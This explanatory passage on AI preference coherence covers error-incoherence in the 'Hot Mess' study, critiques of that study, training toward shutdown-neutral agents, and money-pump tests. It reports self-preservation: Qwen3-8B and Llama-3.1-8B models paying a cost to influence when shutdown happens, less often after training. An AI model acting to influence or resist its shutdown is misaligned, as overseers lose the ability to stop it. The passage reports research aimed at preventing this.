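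Part of the relationship between consistency and accuracy arises because better models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the arbitrage profit on particular checks, the forecasts did better on those checks but not reliably on others, and they were no more accurate. A forecaster could pass several of the checks without any knowledge of the subject by answering 50 per cent to every question.

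### Errors that vary between attempts

Some researchers use "incoherence" to mean unpredictable error, which is different from breaking the axioms. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, gave models the same task many times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average result, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure whether preferences are coherent. The scholar who accepts the dean's three swaps every time has cyclic preferences but shows no variance, and an archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the target has an error-incoherence of 1 even if her preferences are coherent.

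A model that rarely fails can still have a high error-incoherence. Suppose a model writes a program that passes a single test with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average squared error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1−p). Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of p. A model that passes nine times out of ten therefore scores 0.9, which is higher than the score of 0 for a model that always fails.

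Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true of longer attempts compared with shorter ones at the same question, even though accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent often cannot undo an action and try again.

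Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective.

The paper drew several objections:

- *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper and its publicity slide between the technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary one. A commenter on the post adds that the measure has little to do with whether a system reasons incoherently.
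- *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the models tested, so they cannot support the conclusion.
- *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and different remedies.

The first objection is right about the axioms, since the experiments do not test whether a model's preferences are complete or transitive. According to *From drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon*, an author of the paper has since suggested a narrower label, something like "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract had "incoherence". The findings still matter to a dealer, because an agent that randomly accepts some bad offers can lose money even if its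 underlying preferences are coherent.

### Training models to have gaps

Thornley and his collaborators have tried to train agents to have incomplete preferences. They want an agent that does not resist being switched off, because it has no preference between a longer and a shorter run. It should still prefer some runs to others of the same length, so that it does useful work however long it has.

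Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents that move around a grid. The training reduces an agent's reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so it learns to vary them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the measure of success, called neutrality, as

−Σ Pr(L = l)·log₂ Pr(L = l),

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the run has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47.

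Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to more complex agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language models achieved nearly the maximum score for usefulness. The researchers then tested them in an unfamiliar setting, where they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these results:

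| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training clearly affected the models' behavior on tasks it had not used. But the trained models still fairly often gave something up to change the length of their run, which an agent with no preference about that length has no reason to do.

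Random choice could also be a sign of indifference, unless it continues when one length becomes slightly more rewarding. The experiments show that small language models can be trained, using a reward designed for the purpose, to produce some of the behaviour expected of incomplete preferences. They do not show whether that behaviour would survive further training or arise without such a reward.

### Stated choices and actual losses

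A model's hypothetical choice between a parrot and a car has no consequences for it. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum, though the answers were still only statements. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

*Do LLMs have desires* describes a way to test whether a model's preferences affect its effort. The test requires tasks on which a model does better when it tries harder. Telling models to do their best did not improve their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but it did improve some writing, including persuasive essays and translations from Chinese. The experimenters could then check whether the prospect of a preferred outcome also improved the writing. *When Preferences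 Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between utility and behaviour, even though its fitted utilities predicted stated choices well.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude Opus 4 could move between virtual rooms with different contents and had coins to spend. Rewards disrupted its stated preferences. It also misjudged its spending, and sometimes acted as if it had no coins left when it had plenty. A dealer might take money from an agent that loses track of its spending, even if the agent's preferences aren't cyclic.

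Paleka and colleagues calculated the arbitrage profits they report, but nobody collected them. In 2024 they suggested that researchers could extend their approach to intransitive choices, which an arbitrageur might exploit, but published money-pump tests on language models are hard to find. Such a test would need to make the model risk losing something that matters for its task, and to offer it trades both within one conversation and across separate ones. A model that keeps one preference ordering throughout a conversation might be safe within it, but separate copies with different orderings could together accept a full cycle of trades and end with a loss.
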